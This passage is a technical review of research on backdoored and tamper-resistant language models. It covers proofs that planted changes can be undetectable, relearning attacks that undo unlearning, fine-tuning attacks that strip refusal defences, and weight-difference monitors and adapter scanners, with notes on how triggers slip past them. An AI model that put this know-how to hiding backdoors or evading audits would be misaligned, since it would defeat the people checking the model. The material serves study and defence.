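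They conjecture that no practical test can detect the change, but have no proof. The standard argument from sparse PCA does not apply, because it needs a random secret direction, and here an auditor could estimate the direction from the network itself. Neural Cleanse identified none of the backdoors in 16 combinations of network, dataset and classes. The attack worked on 85–100% of triggered images, but the triggers often worked without the backdoor. In one vision transformer, the trigger that turned cars into trucks worked on 91% of images in the clean model and 95% in the backdoored one, so the hidden change added very little. In another, which classified blood cells, the success rate rose from 0% to 89%, which is much better evidence that the change matters.

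### Limits that apply to every detector

Other arguments against a universal detector do not depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* and prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. A detector therefore has to rely on assumptions about the attack, even if its designers don't state them. Detectors can still succeed against particular attacks, and many do.

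Khaddaj and colleagues give an example, cats with hats, that no amount of computing would resolve, because there is no difference to find. The auditor needs outside information, such as where the pictures came from or what the model is supposed to do.

Audits that search for outliers in the covariance also assume that a backdoor adds variance which ordinary training does not. The cryptographic constructions show that this assumption can fail even when the auditor sees everything and uses the best efficient test. Pichler et al. and Khaddaj et al. show that replacing it with another assumption would make the audit miss different backdoors.

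### What if the auditor has the original?

The random networks of Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues have no original to compare them with. The dishonest trainer builds the model from scratch, and an honest training run with other random numbers would give different weights. The client can defeat these white-box backdoors by supplying the random numbers and having the trainer prove that it used them, but only if the client knows which training algorithm to ask for.

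Eggen and colleagues explicitly exclude an auditor who has the clean model. Their altered model differs from it only in the output layer, so such an auditor could find the altered layer immediately by subtracting one model from the other.

Choudhary and colleagues claim that their result covers an auditor who has the original weights. They argue that subtracting those weights leaves either noise or noise plus a spike, and that the auditor cannot tell which. But subtraction does reveal that somebody has altered the model, and where. The auditor could then demand an explanation for the noise, or use the original model instead.

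The argument also seems to have a gap when the attack alters several layers. The proof sketch explains why the sizes of the spikes stay hidden, but it doesn't deal with the positions of the altered neurons. The hidden direction in each later layer involves only neurons whose weights the attacker altered in the layer before, and an auditor can identify those neurons by subtracting the original weights. Suppose each layer has 512 neurons, the hidden direction has 22 nonzero entries, and the attacker alters 44 neurons per layer. Having the original lets the auditor search 44 coordinates instead of 512, which lowers the added variance that ordinary PCA needs from about 3.4 to about 1.

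These results therefore show at best that an auditor who compares a model with its original cannot tell what the difference is for. None of them shows that a change can escape an auditor who checks only whether the two differ.

### Do the proofs cover language models?

No white-box result here applies to a language model trained in the ordinary way. The proofs for random networks require hidden layers that are random matrices frozen before training, but a transformer's hidden layers change during training. Choudhary and colleagues say their undetectability theorem doesn't depend on the task, but they tested only on images and leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text.

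Two other lines of work do deal with language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The construction gives white-box undetectability, but even the honest models must contain scrambled programs, and the method is far too slow to use. Eggen and colleagues discuss backdoors by Draguns and colleagues that no efficient auditor can trigger without the secret, even with access to the weights. An auditor may still be able to see that the weights contain something unusual, so these backdoors are not fully undetectable.

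By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who only contribute training data. They cannot install a secret rule for which inputs are triggers if that rule is too hard for the defender to learn. The proof covers cases where the model learns the rule only from the labels of poisoned examples. Training that successfully installs the rule is then itself a method for learning it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule to about the same accuracy.

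Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard problem in cryptography, neither did better than chance.

This theorem is of limited help to an auditor because the defender needs a representative set of triggered inputs, correctly labelled. An auditor who suspects a backdoor but has never seen it work has no such set. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It is still unknown whether a change to an ordinary fine-tuned language model can be provably undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

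### How safe are the assumptions?

Except for the statistical result, the white-box guarantees depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and AI models helped refute several well-known assumptions of this kind in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two other assumptions, about finding three numbers that sum to zero and finding shortest routes in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced that proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

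The undetectability proofs do not use any of these three hypotheses, and refuting the hypotheses does not automatically break the proofs' own assumptions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams sped up problems that already had polynomial-time algorithms, lowering one exponent from 2 to 1.9992 and another from 3 to 2.9995. To detect the hidden spikes efficiently, an auditor would need a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem where none is known.

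The Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a different kind of claim, because a 3-SAT algorithm could disprove it by beating exponential time and still be slower than any polynomial. Planted clique can already be solved in about $n^{\log n}$ steps by searching through all small groups, which is more than any polynomial but much less than exponential. Choudhary and colleagues note that sparse PCA also has algorithms that beat exponential time. Translating a lattice problem into 3-SAT makes it much larger, which can cancel the gain from a faster 3-SAT algorithm.

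The refutations weaken the usual reason for trusting such assumptions, which is that experts have searched for fast algorithms for decades without finding any. The same was true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A fast enough algorithm for sparse PCA would expose the hidden spikes of Goldwasser and Choudhary and their colleagues to any auditor who ran it. The first layers that Bogdanov and colleagues construct would stay just as hard to tell from honest ones, though a fast algorithm for lattice problems might let outsiders find colliding inputs.

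## Experiments on changes that survive further training

The proofs above concern auditors, who try to find a change. A remover can try to undo a change without finding it first. The best-studied case is unlearning, where the modifier is a developer and the remover is an attacker.

*Unlearning* means training an already trained model to lose some knowledge or habit. The developer uses a *forget set* of texts containing the unwanted material and a *retain set* of harmless texts, often on related subjects. Training raises the model's error on the forget set while trying to keep its error on the retain set unchanged. A *relearning attack* then fine-tunes the model to bring the material back. To check whether fine-tuning recovers old knowledge or teaches it again, researchers can fine-tune on one part of the deleted material and test on another. If training on half of a set of biology questions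 restores the answers to the other half, the model probably still contained those answers in some form.

Further training easily reverses most unlearning. One unlearning method, RMU, pushes a layer's activations on dangerous texts towards random directions. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning RMU-treated models on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of their hazardous capabilities. Relearning also weakened the effect of the method presented in *BLADE* (2026), even though that method had scored 0.970 out of 1 on one test, against 0.828 for the next best of eight methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports attacks on 11 unlearned versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some other versions seemed to resist the attacks, but they regained little accuracy only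 because unlearning had already wrecked their general abilities.

### Why ordinary unlearning is easy to undo

Sondej and colleagues attribute this shallowness to overlap between the edits for different facts. A layer's update is built from activations and output gradients, so it affects every input that produces a similar activation. In a small Llama model, the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped by 84% with the update for another country's capital, but by only 7–10% with updates for facts like "water contains hydrogen". A developer who follows the raw gradient to delete the fact about Paris therefore also damages what the model knows about other capitals, such as Madrid. Someone trying to undo the deletion is likely to restore the fact about Paris by fine-tuning the model on other capitals.

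To measure this, the researchers recorded the activations entering layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B on dangerous biology texts and computed the top 400 principal components. For a weight change $\Delta W$, they then calculated

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\,V_{50}\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\,V_{400}\|_F^2},$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the top $k$ components. This is the share of the change's squared size within the top 400 components that falls in the top 50. If the change were spread evenly, the share would be 12.5%. A simulated remover, who fine-tuned on the biology texts for 50 steps, had a share of 34%. Earlier unlearning methods had 33–41%, and RepSelect about 6%. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the remover and the earlier methods had 50–62% and RepSelect about 4%.

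So the earlier methods and the remover favour the same directions. But two-thirds of the remover's measured update on Llama lay outside the top 50 components, and the calculation leaves out the thousands of directions beyond the top 400. Fine-tuning also changes the lower directions, but less strongly.

The researchers conclude that a durable edit should be made in the low-variance subspace, which they describe as specific to the material being removed. Individual texts give some support for this description. The top components respond to broad themes such as epidemics, and the lower ones to niche details such as the name of one laboratory strain. But the variances are evidence against it. The top ten components account for 19.3% of the variance on the forget texts and 4.5% on the retain texts, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400 the ratio is only 1.4, so these components distinguish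 the two sets less well. A better argument for using them is that harmless texts hardly vary along them, so an edit there does little damage to how the model handles those texts, and the developer can make a stronger one.

The best evidence that location matters comes from an experiment that confined the unlearning update to one band of components at a time. In general, updates to lower-variance bands removed more of the material, and relearning restored less of it. For one harmful tendency in Qwen, updates to higher-variance bands seemed to work better at first, but relearning undid more of their effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues for the same conclusion using a different method, which removes the dominant components of the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Its controls remove the same number of middle components or random directions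 instead.

### How RepSelect places the edit

RepSelect changes only a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts that process each token separately. It works as follows:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass. This brings out behaviour that the model normally suppresses, so that the next step can target it.
2. With the adapter active, add up the gradients that would raise the model's error on the forget set, giving one matrix $G$ for each weight matrix.
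3. Find the top $k$ singular directions of $G$, with $k=512$ by default, and damp them.
4. Change the weights once, in proportion to the damped matrix, and throw the adapter away.

The damping replaces each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th singular direction, $\lambda_i$ its singular value, and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest of the $k$ singular values. The part of $a$ along $v_i$ shrinks by a factor of $\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min}$. If the first singular value is 100 times the last, only 1% of the activation along the first direction remains, while the last direction keeps its full strength. RepSelect treats the output gradients in the same way. In practice it applies both operations directly to $G$, which gives the same result.

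If $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of $G$, damping both sides changes each of the first $k$ singular values to $\sigma_k^2/\sigma_i$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if $\sigma_k=1$, a direction with a singular value of 100 ends with 0.01. This reverses the order of the first $k$ directions, and none of the edit's singular values exceeds $\sigma_k$ times the step size. The paper doesn't report the absolute size of the final edit or any test of whether an auditor could detect it.

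Dividing each direction by its singular value is close to whitening. A variant that the researchers now recommend takes the directions from the retain set and divides by the squared singular values. These approximate the variances on harmless text, so the update is roughly

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,G\,\Sigma_a^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of the activations and output gradients on the retain set. To a second-order approximation, this has the greatest effect on the forget set for a given effect on the retain set. RepSelect applies it only within the top $k$ directions, because estimates of the smaller variances are unreliable. The developer thus runs into the same shortage of data as an auditor who tries to whiten every direction.

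### The main test

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five earlier methods on three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite). Their five datasets covered dangerous biology, cyberattacks, facts about real people, cruelty to animals, and sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they believe). Unlearning had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a fixed amount (a KL divergence of 0.01), so that no method could appear durable by badly damaging the model. To attack the unlearning, they then fine-tuned the model for ten passes over separate examples of the deleted material. The score was the highest average probability per token that the model gave to the reference answers at any point in the attack. Each method had 30 tuning trials against this attack.

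In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the answer probability after a relearning attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best earlier method, with a median of 10. After the attack, Llama's answer probability on the biology dataset was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% with NPO (which trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers) and 3.8% with RepSelect.

Much of this gap existed before the attack, when NPO stood at 13.7% and RepSelect at 2.0% within the limit on disruption. Fine-tuning then restored 1.1 of the 2.3 percentage points that NPO had removed and 1.8 of the 14 points that RepSelect had removed. About half of NPO's reduction therefore survived, compared with nearly nine-tenths of RepSelect's. RepSelect also did better when the models wrote their own answers. After the attack, these answers contained 28.3% of the words in the reference answers with the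 original model, 25.2% with the best earlier method and 16.9% with RepSelect.

Loosening the limit on disruption from 0.003 to 0.3 lowered the answer probability after relearning from 7.7% to 0.5%. But at the looser limit, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.713 to 0.494.

The results for harmful tendencies are much weaker. On cruelty to animals, RepSelect left the answer probability only 13% below the original model's after the same attack. The researchers point out that the metric is per token, so the reduction compounds to leave $0.87^{50}\approx 0.1\%$ of the original probability for a 50-token answer. But this applies to one wording, and a model can give cruel advice in many others. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning the unlearned models raised the probability of the harmful answers from 0.128 to 0.178 on Llama and from 0.090 to 0.183 on Qwen. The original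 models had scored 0.156 and 0.128, so the remover ended up with models more likely to give these answers than the ones the developer had started with.

### Removers who know the method

A remover who knows about RepSelect could train in the low-variance directions, where the edit lies. Sondej and colleagues tried two such attacks. In the first, the remover estimates the top directions from their own examples and damps those directions in every update, just as the developer did. For Llama on biology, the attack raised the answer probability from 0.017 to 0.023, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 0.033. The attack also recovered less than plain fine-tuning on Qwen and on the animal cruelty data.

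In the second attack, the remover deletes the top 512 directions from each update and trains only in the rest. The table gives the answer probability on Llama and biology under this attack and several others:

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on related dangerous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on biology web pages | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
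| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning only in low-variance directions | | | 2.7% |

Aiming at the right subspace helps little, possibly because the subspace is very large. Removing 512 directions from a layer with 4,096 inputs leaves 3,584, and the remover has to estimate which of them matter using different examples and a model that has already been edited. Damping also discards the strongest part of the remover's own gradient.

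People often round a model's weights, or *quantize* them, to save memory. A known weakness of unlearning is that this can erase an edit that is small compared with the rounding steps. RepSelect's edit survived the rounding tests, but this is only weak evidence that the edit is large, because a small change spread over many weights can survive rounding on average.

The appendix also contains a proof about how far the remover's update can overlap with the edit. If the edit lies entirely outside the top $k$ directions of $G$, and the remover's total update is proportional to $G$, then the overlapping share of that update is

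$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

This need not be tiny, since $\epsilon_{512}$ would be about 23% if $\sigma_i^2$ fell off as $1/i$ over 4,096 directions. The assumptions are also idealised, because RepSelect damps the top directions without removing them completely, and the gradient changes over a long fine-tuning run. More importantly, the proof only bounds how far the remover can reverse the edit itself. The model could still relearn the material through new changes in the top directions that leave the edit in place.

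The paper extends the argument to attempts to remove the edit with LoRA, arguing that an adapter aligns with the directions of highest variance and so has no overlap with the edit. Its own measurements offer little support for this. In Llama 3.2 3B, an adapter trained on the forget set had 13–16% of its measured squared size in the top 50 of 400 components, hardly more than the 12.5% expected if it were spread evenly.

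### Safeguards that restrict the remover

RepSelect leaves the remover free to train in any direction. Other researchers have used low-variance directions to restrict the training itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, present GuardSpace, a method for companies that want to fine-tune a model without weakening its refusals. They record the activations $X$ of each layer on harmful prompts and find the *null space* of $XX^\top$, the directions in which these activations have no component at all. With $P$ as the projection onto this space, they replace the usual LoRA update $BA$ with $BAP$. Since $PX=0$,

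$$(W'+BAP)X=W'X,$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. Whatever the adapter learns, the layer's response to those prompts stays the same.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples. The model gave unsafe replies to 56.0% of new harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.4% with the best earlier defence and 3.6% with GuardSpace. With 20% harmful examples, the rates were 60.0%, 20.8% and 2.4%. But whoever runs the training has to include $P$, and a remover who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. When the researchers left $P$ out, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.6% to 52.0%.

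In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to build the restriction into the released model by inserting a gate after the last transformer layer. The gate projects each activation $h$ onto directions along which activations on known harmful examples are small, then divides the length of the projection by the length of $h$. If this ratio is below a threshold, the gate treats the example as harmful and blocks its gradient from reaching the earlier layers. A second component cancels the gate's effect on the model's outputs.

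Across six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning did not change the success rate of harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the rate stayed at 1%, compared with 74% after the same fine-tuning without the gate. This follows almost directly from the set-up. The remover trained only layers below the gate, and the developers had set the threshold to block every harmful example they held, including those in the remover's data. The blocked examples therefore produced no gradient to update those layers.

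The threat model also assumes that the remover won't delete or bypass the gate. Huang and colleagues say that harmful examples outside the developer's collection could get through and gradually distort the activations the gate depends on. On the hardest dataset, the gate blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama. The gate may make casual attacks harder, but these tests provide little evidence about whether it would stop a remover with full control of the weights.

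### Longer and better-tuned attacks

Defences often look much stronger in their designers' tests than in independent ones. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models, including five with published defences, and tuned each attack separately for each model. They scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most 10%. Every model had a worst-case compliance score above 0.74. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test even before the attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one.

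The strength of the attack greatly affected the results. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, this cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

Sometimes an attacker can remove a defence just by training the model for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued one fixed attack for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's on the same 0-to-1 scale. One defence kept harmfulness low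 on one model throughout, though, and in some runs the attack succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers design defences. Each defence protects against a limited attacker, such as one who moves the weights by a bounded distance or takes a few simulated training steps, but someone actually trying to remove the change can exceed those limits.

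These results don't directly refute RepSelect. Most of the defences train a model to refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, whereas RepSelect is meant to remove it. One of the six defences comes from unlearning and trains the model to stay unlearned when its weights shift slightly. Sondej and colleagues tested that approach on Llama with biology knowledge, and the answer probability after relearning was 15.6%, close to the original model's 16.8%.

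An edit's durability may also depend on more than its direction. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares ordinary updates, which treat each weight separately, with updates that use the structure of the whole weight matrix. After relearning, the original answers were harder to extract from models that had been unlearned with the matrix-based updates, whichever unlearning objective was used. The paper suggests that these updates move the activations further from their original position, so relearning has to move them further to undo the edit. RepSelect might benefit from the same effect, since low-variance directions allow a larger edit for the same disruption.

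### Resistance that depends on how the weights are written

A model can also look resistant merely because its weights are in an inconvenient form. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A predictor outputs $abX$, where $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the remover wants it to output $X$. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is always zero and contains no information about $X$, yet one gradient step sets $a$ to 1 and solves the task. With $a=b=0$, the output is also always zero, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. No test of the two models' outputs at release would show which one is durable.

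Large models allow a similar change. In a transformer's attention layers, the model compares tokens by multiplying *queries* by *keys*. Multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every output the same but changes the speed of training. In terms of the original weights, gradient descent takes steps $\alpha^2$ times smaller for the queries and $\alpha^2$ times larger for the keys. With $\alpha=8$, both factors are 64.

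Rosati and colleagues applied this to two published models with 6.9 billion parameters. The developers had trained one of them on data from which they had filtered dangerous biology, and had reported that the filtering made the model harder to fine-tune for that subject. The new experiments gave each model 293 training steps on biology questions, with three runs per setting:

| Model | Scaling factor | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions | Median steps to reach 60% in training |
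|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model had, and made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered model had. Rosati and colleagues call the reported resistance an artefact of the parameterization. That seems right for learning speed, but less certain for how well the model performs after training. On new questions, rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 percentage points to 6. Results varied by several points between runs, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap is real.

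They saw the same effect after making a small language model unlearn a task. Rescaling by a factor of 32 cut the training needed to recover the task from 280 steps to 25, though they made this comparison only once. They conclude that a guarantee of durability has to hold for whichever equivalent version of the model retrains fastest, among those that someone trying to undo the change can reach.

### Which removers RepSelect has faced

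Sondej and colleagues didn't test whether rescaling the weights before fine-tuning makes the edit easier to remove. Llama's MLP blocks, which RepSelect edits, allow a similar rescaling, because multiplying one of the three weight matrices by a constant and dividing another by it leaves the outputs unchanged. The paper's attack in the low-variance directions is a partial substitute for that test. It used steps 3 and 10 times as large as those of ordinary fine-tuning, which should speed up learning where the edit lies. The larger steps recovered no more, and the largest ones destroyed the model. So slow training in those directions is probably not the only reason the edit lasts.

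The remover's resources were modest, however. For biology, the remover made ten passes over 282 short texts, a total of 2,820 examples, which is about a tenth of the 27,000 in the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues. Because Sondej and colleagues set the learning rate so that recovery levelled off within the ten passes, more passes over the same texts would probably achieve little. A remover with thousands of new texts on the subject might do better, partly by teaching the model the facts again, which no edit to the weights can prevent.

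For dangerous knowledge, there is good evidence that RepSelect has withstood attempts to undo it with a few hundred relevant examples, including attempts by people who knew how it worked. However, those informed attempts were tested only on Llama and Qwen, and the method's designers produced all of the results. For harmful tendencies, a few hundred examples are enough to undo much of the effect.

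RepSelect also only deletes things, and nobody in these experiments used it to plant a backdoor, so it is unknown whether a new behaviour would last as long in the same directions. The mildest attack in the table, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, left RepSelect's edit fully effective. This may be the most relevant result for backdoors, because people who download a backdoored model mostly fine-tune it for their own purposes, without trying to remove anything. If a backdoor in low-variance directions also survived such fine-tuning, it could persist through ordinary use, and removing it would depend on whether an auditor could find it.

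## Experiments on reading the weights of language models

Someone who downloads a language model without its training data can often get the original model and subtract its weights from those of the downloaded one. Changes in low-variance directions are much harder to hide from this comparison than from one based on activations.

### Quiet in the activations, visible in the weights

Suppose a modifier adds a change of rank one to a layer,

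$$\Delta W = s\,u v^\top ,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors and $s$ is the size of the change. For an input $a$, the layer's output then moves by $s\,(v^\top a)\,u$. If ordinary inputs have mean zero and variance $\lambda$ along $v$, the mean squared change in output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W a\|^2 = s^2\, v^\top \Sigma v = s^2\lambda .$$

The only nonzero singular value of $\Delta W$ is $s$, whatever $\lambda$ is. With $s=1$, the mean squared change on ordinary inputs is 0.01 when $\lambda=0.01$ and 400 times larger, 4, when $\lambda=4$. An auditor who subtracts the original weights finds a singular value of 1 in both cases.

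The change can still create a backdoor in the low-variance case. If a trigger shifts the input by 3 units along $v$, the output moves by 3 units in both the low-variance and high-variance cases. That is 30 times the typical response to ordinary inputs in the low-variance case, but only 1.5 times in the high-variance case.

A shift of 3 units along the low-variance direction is also 30 standard deviations, which a whitened audit would detect if it included any triggered inputs. Someone modifying the model more cautiously might limit the shift to six standard deviations, which is 0.6 units in the low-variance direction and 12 in the other. Moving the output by 3 would then take a weight change of size 5 in the low-variance direction and 0.25 in the other. The low-variance backdoor therefore needs a weight change 20 times as large for a trigger that is equally conspicuous after whitening.

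Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive a more general version of this cost. They ask for the smallest change to one layer that gives chosen new outputs on some inputs and preserves the outputs on others. If the columns of $Z$ are the layer's inputs and the columns of $D$ are the required movements of its outputs, the answer is

$$\Delta W^* = D\,Z^{+},$$

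where $Z^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $Z$. When only one input has to change, and it isn't a combination of the others, the size of this matrix is $\|d\|/\|z_\perp\|$. Here $d$ is the required movement for that input and $z_\perp$ is the part of the input that no combination of the others can reproduce. A trigger that looks to the layer almost like a mixture of ordinary inputs therefore needs a large weight change.

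The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible. Evans and Tanner tested it on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. They trained one layer at a time to relabel a point, with a penalty on large changes to the layer. In all seven successful cases, the change was larger than the theoretical minimum, and the closest was 0.110 against a minimum of 0.104. In a ten-layer linear network, the total change needed to relabel a point shrank as they let more layers change, so someone modifying a network can reduce the trace in any one layer by spreading the change across several.

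### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to monitor a model while people are using it:

1. In each layer, subtract the original weights from the suspect's for two matrices, the ones through which the attention and MLP blocks write their results into the activation that passes from layer to layer.
2. Take the top 20 output-side singular vectors of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.
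3. Run the model on ordinary conversations, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The ranges have part of the same effect as whitening. If ordinary activations hardly vary along a monitored direction, its range is narrow, so a trigger is hard to hide there because even a small shift along that direction moves the activation outside the range.

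The monitor was tested on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. It flagged 0.20% to 0.70% of ordinary conversations.

In the ninth set-up, the monitor caught only 67%. That model responded to any of three triggers, two of which were "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these words were so common in the ordinary conversations that they had already widened the ranges. When the researchers retrained the model with three rare triggers, the share caught before the model started to reply rose from 27% to 53%. But the share caught by the end of the reply rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words seem to explain at most some of the misses.

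The monitor caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts on the five models that were backdoored through reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. A simpler detector, which measures how far a prompt's activations have moved from the original model's, caught 11.5% to 97.4% at a false positive rate of 2%. This detector adds up the movement in every direction, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning can obscure the trigger's effect.

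The monitor also flagged conversations about deleted topics in three unlearned models. It flagged 95% of them with a model whose developers had disrupted its representations of harmful content, 91% with one trained to forget Harry Potter, and 36% with one treated with RMU. Cancelling the flagged directions restored much of the RMU model's dangerous biology knowledge, raising its test score from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. This required narrower ranges, which flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. The same treatment failed on the Harry Potter model, which still named the wrong author, even though the monitor had flagged deleted topics more often in that model than in the RMU model.

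### Audits of released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three widely used chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each with the base model it came from and ran all three on the same million conversations. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities and had another language model summarise, in at most ten words, what these had in common.

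The summaries pointed to several features of the fine-tuning. For Qwen, 2.3% of summaries mentioned emoji, compared with 0.1% for OLMo and 0.2% for Llama. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Refusals were more prominent for Llama and Qwen than for OLMo.

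OLMo's developers have published its training data, so researchers can check what the directions miss. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of the sampled data and appeared in three of the summaries, while political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and appeared in none. A topic's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether it reaches the top directions. Zhong and Raghunathan's explanation is that a topic can be present in the data without changing the model's behaviour much.

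The summaries can also omit information that the directions contain. Of the ten conversations that a longer summary described for one Llama direction, only the two most extreme were about Chinese politics. The ten-word version didn't mention politics. An auditor relying on such summaries could miss a backdoor even if its trigger occurred among the million conversations.

This kind of audit describes directions only through the conversations that activate them, so it could not reveal the backdoor if the trigger did not occur in the conversations it examined. The live monitor can catch a trigger the first time anyone uses it, but it may miss one that was in the calibration conversations, because the ranges could have widened to include it.

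### Scanning adapters

A platform that hosts many thousands of adapters might prefer a check that doesn't run any of them. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads four attention matrices in one layer of a LoRA adapter and computes five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the matrix
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of them all
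- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are similar in size
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest

A logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested each on 50 new benign adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. All three classified every adapter correctly.

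The shape of the change distinguished poisoned adapters from benign ones better than its size did. A statistic's AUC is the probability that it is higher for a random poisoned adapter than for a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the four matrices, the largest singular value had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65, and the overall size had one of 0.57 to 0.61. The share of the largest singular value had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, and the kurtosis had one of 0.79 to 0.98.

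This is good evidence that the poisoned adapters had something in common, but the test was fairly easy. The same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", appeared in both the training and the test adapters, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms on a platform with 100,000 benign adapters.

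*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that such a statistic can transfer badly between models. The study's adapters classify prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a language model. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the classifier label every attack containing the trigger as benign, with about 95% accuracy on normal prompts. Lelle's weight statistic measures how uneven the size of the change is across the adapter's matrices. Its AUC was 1.000 on that model, 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B.

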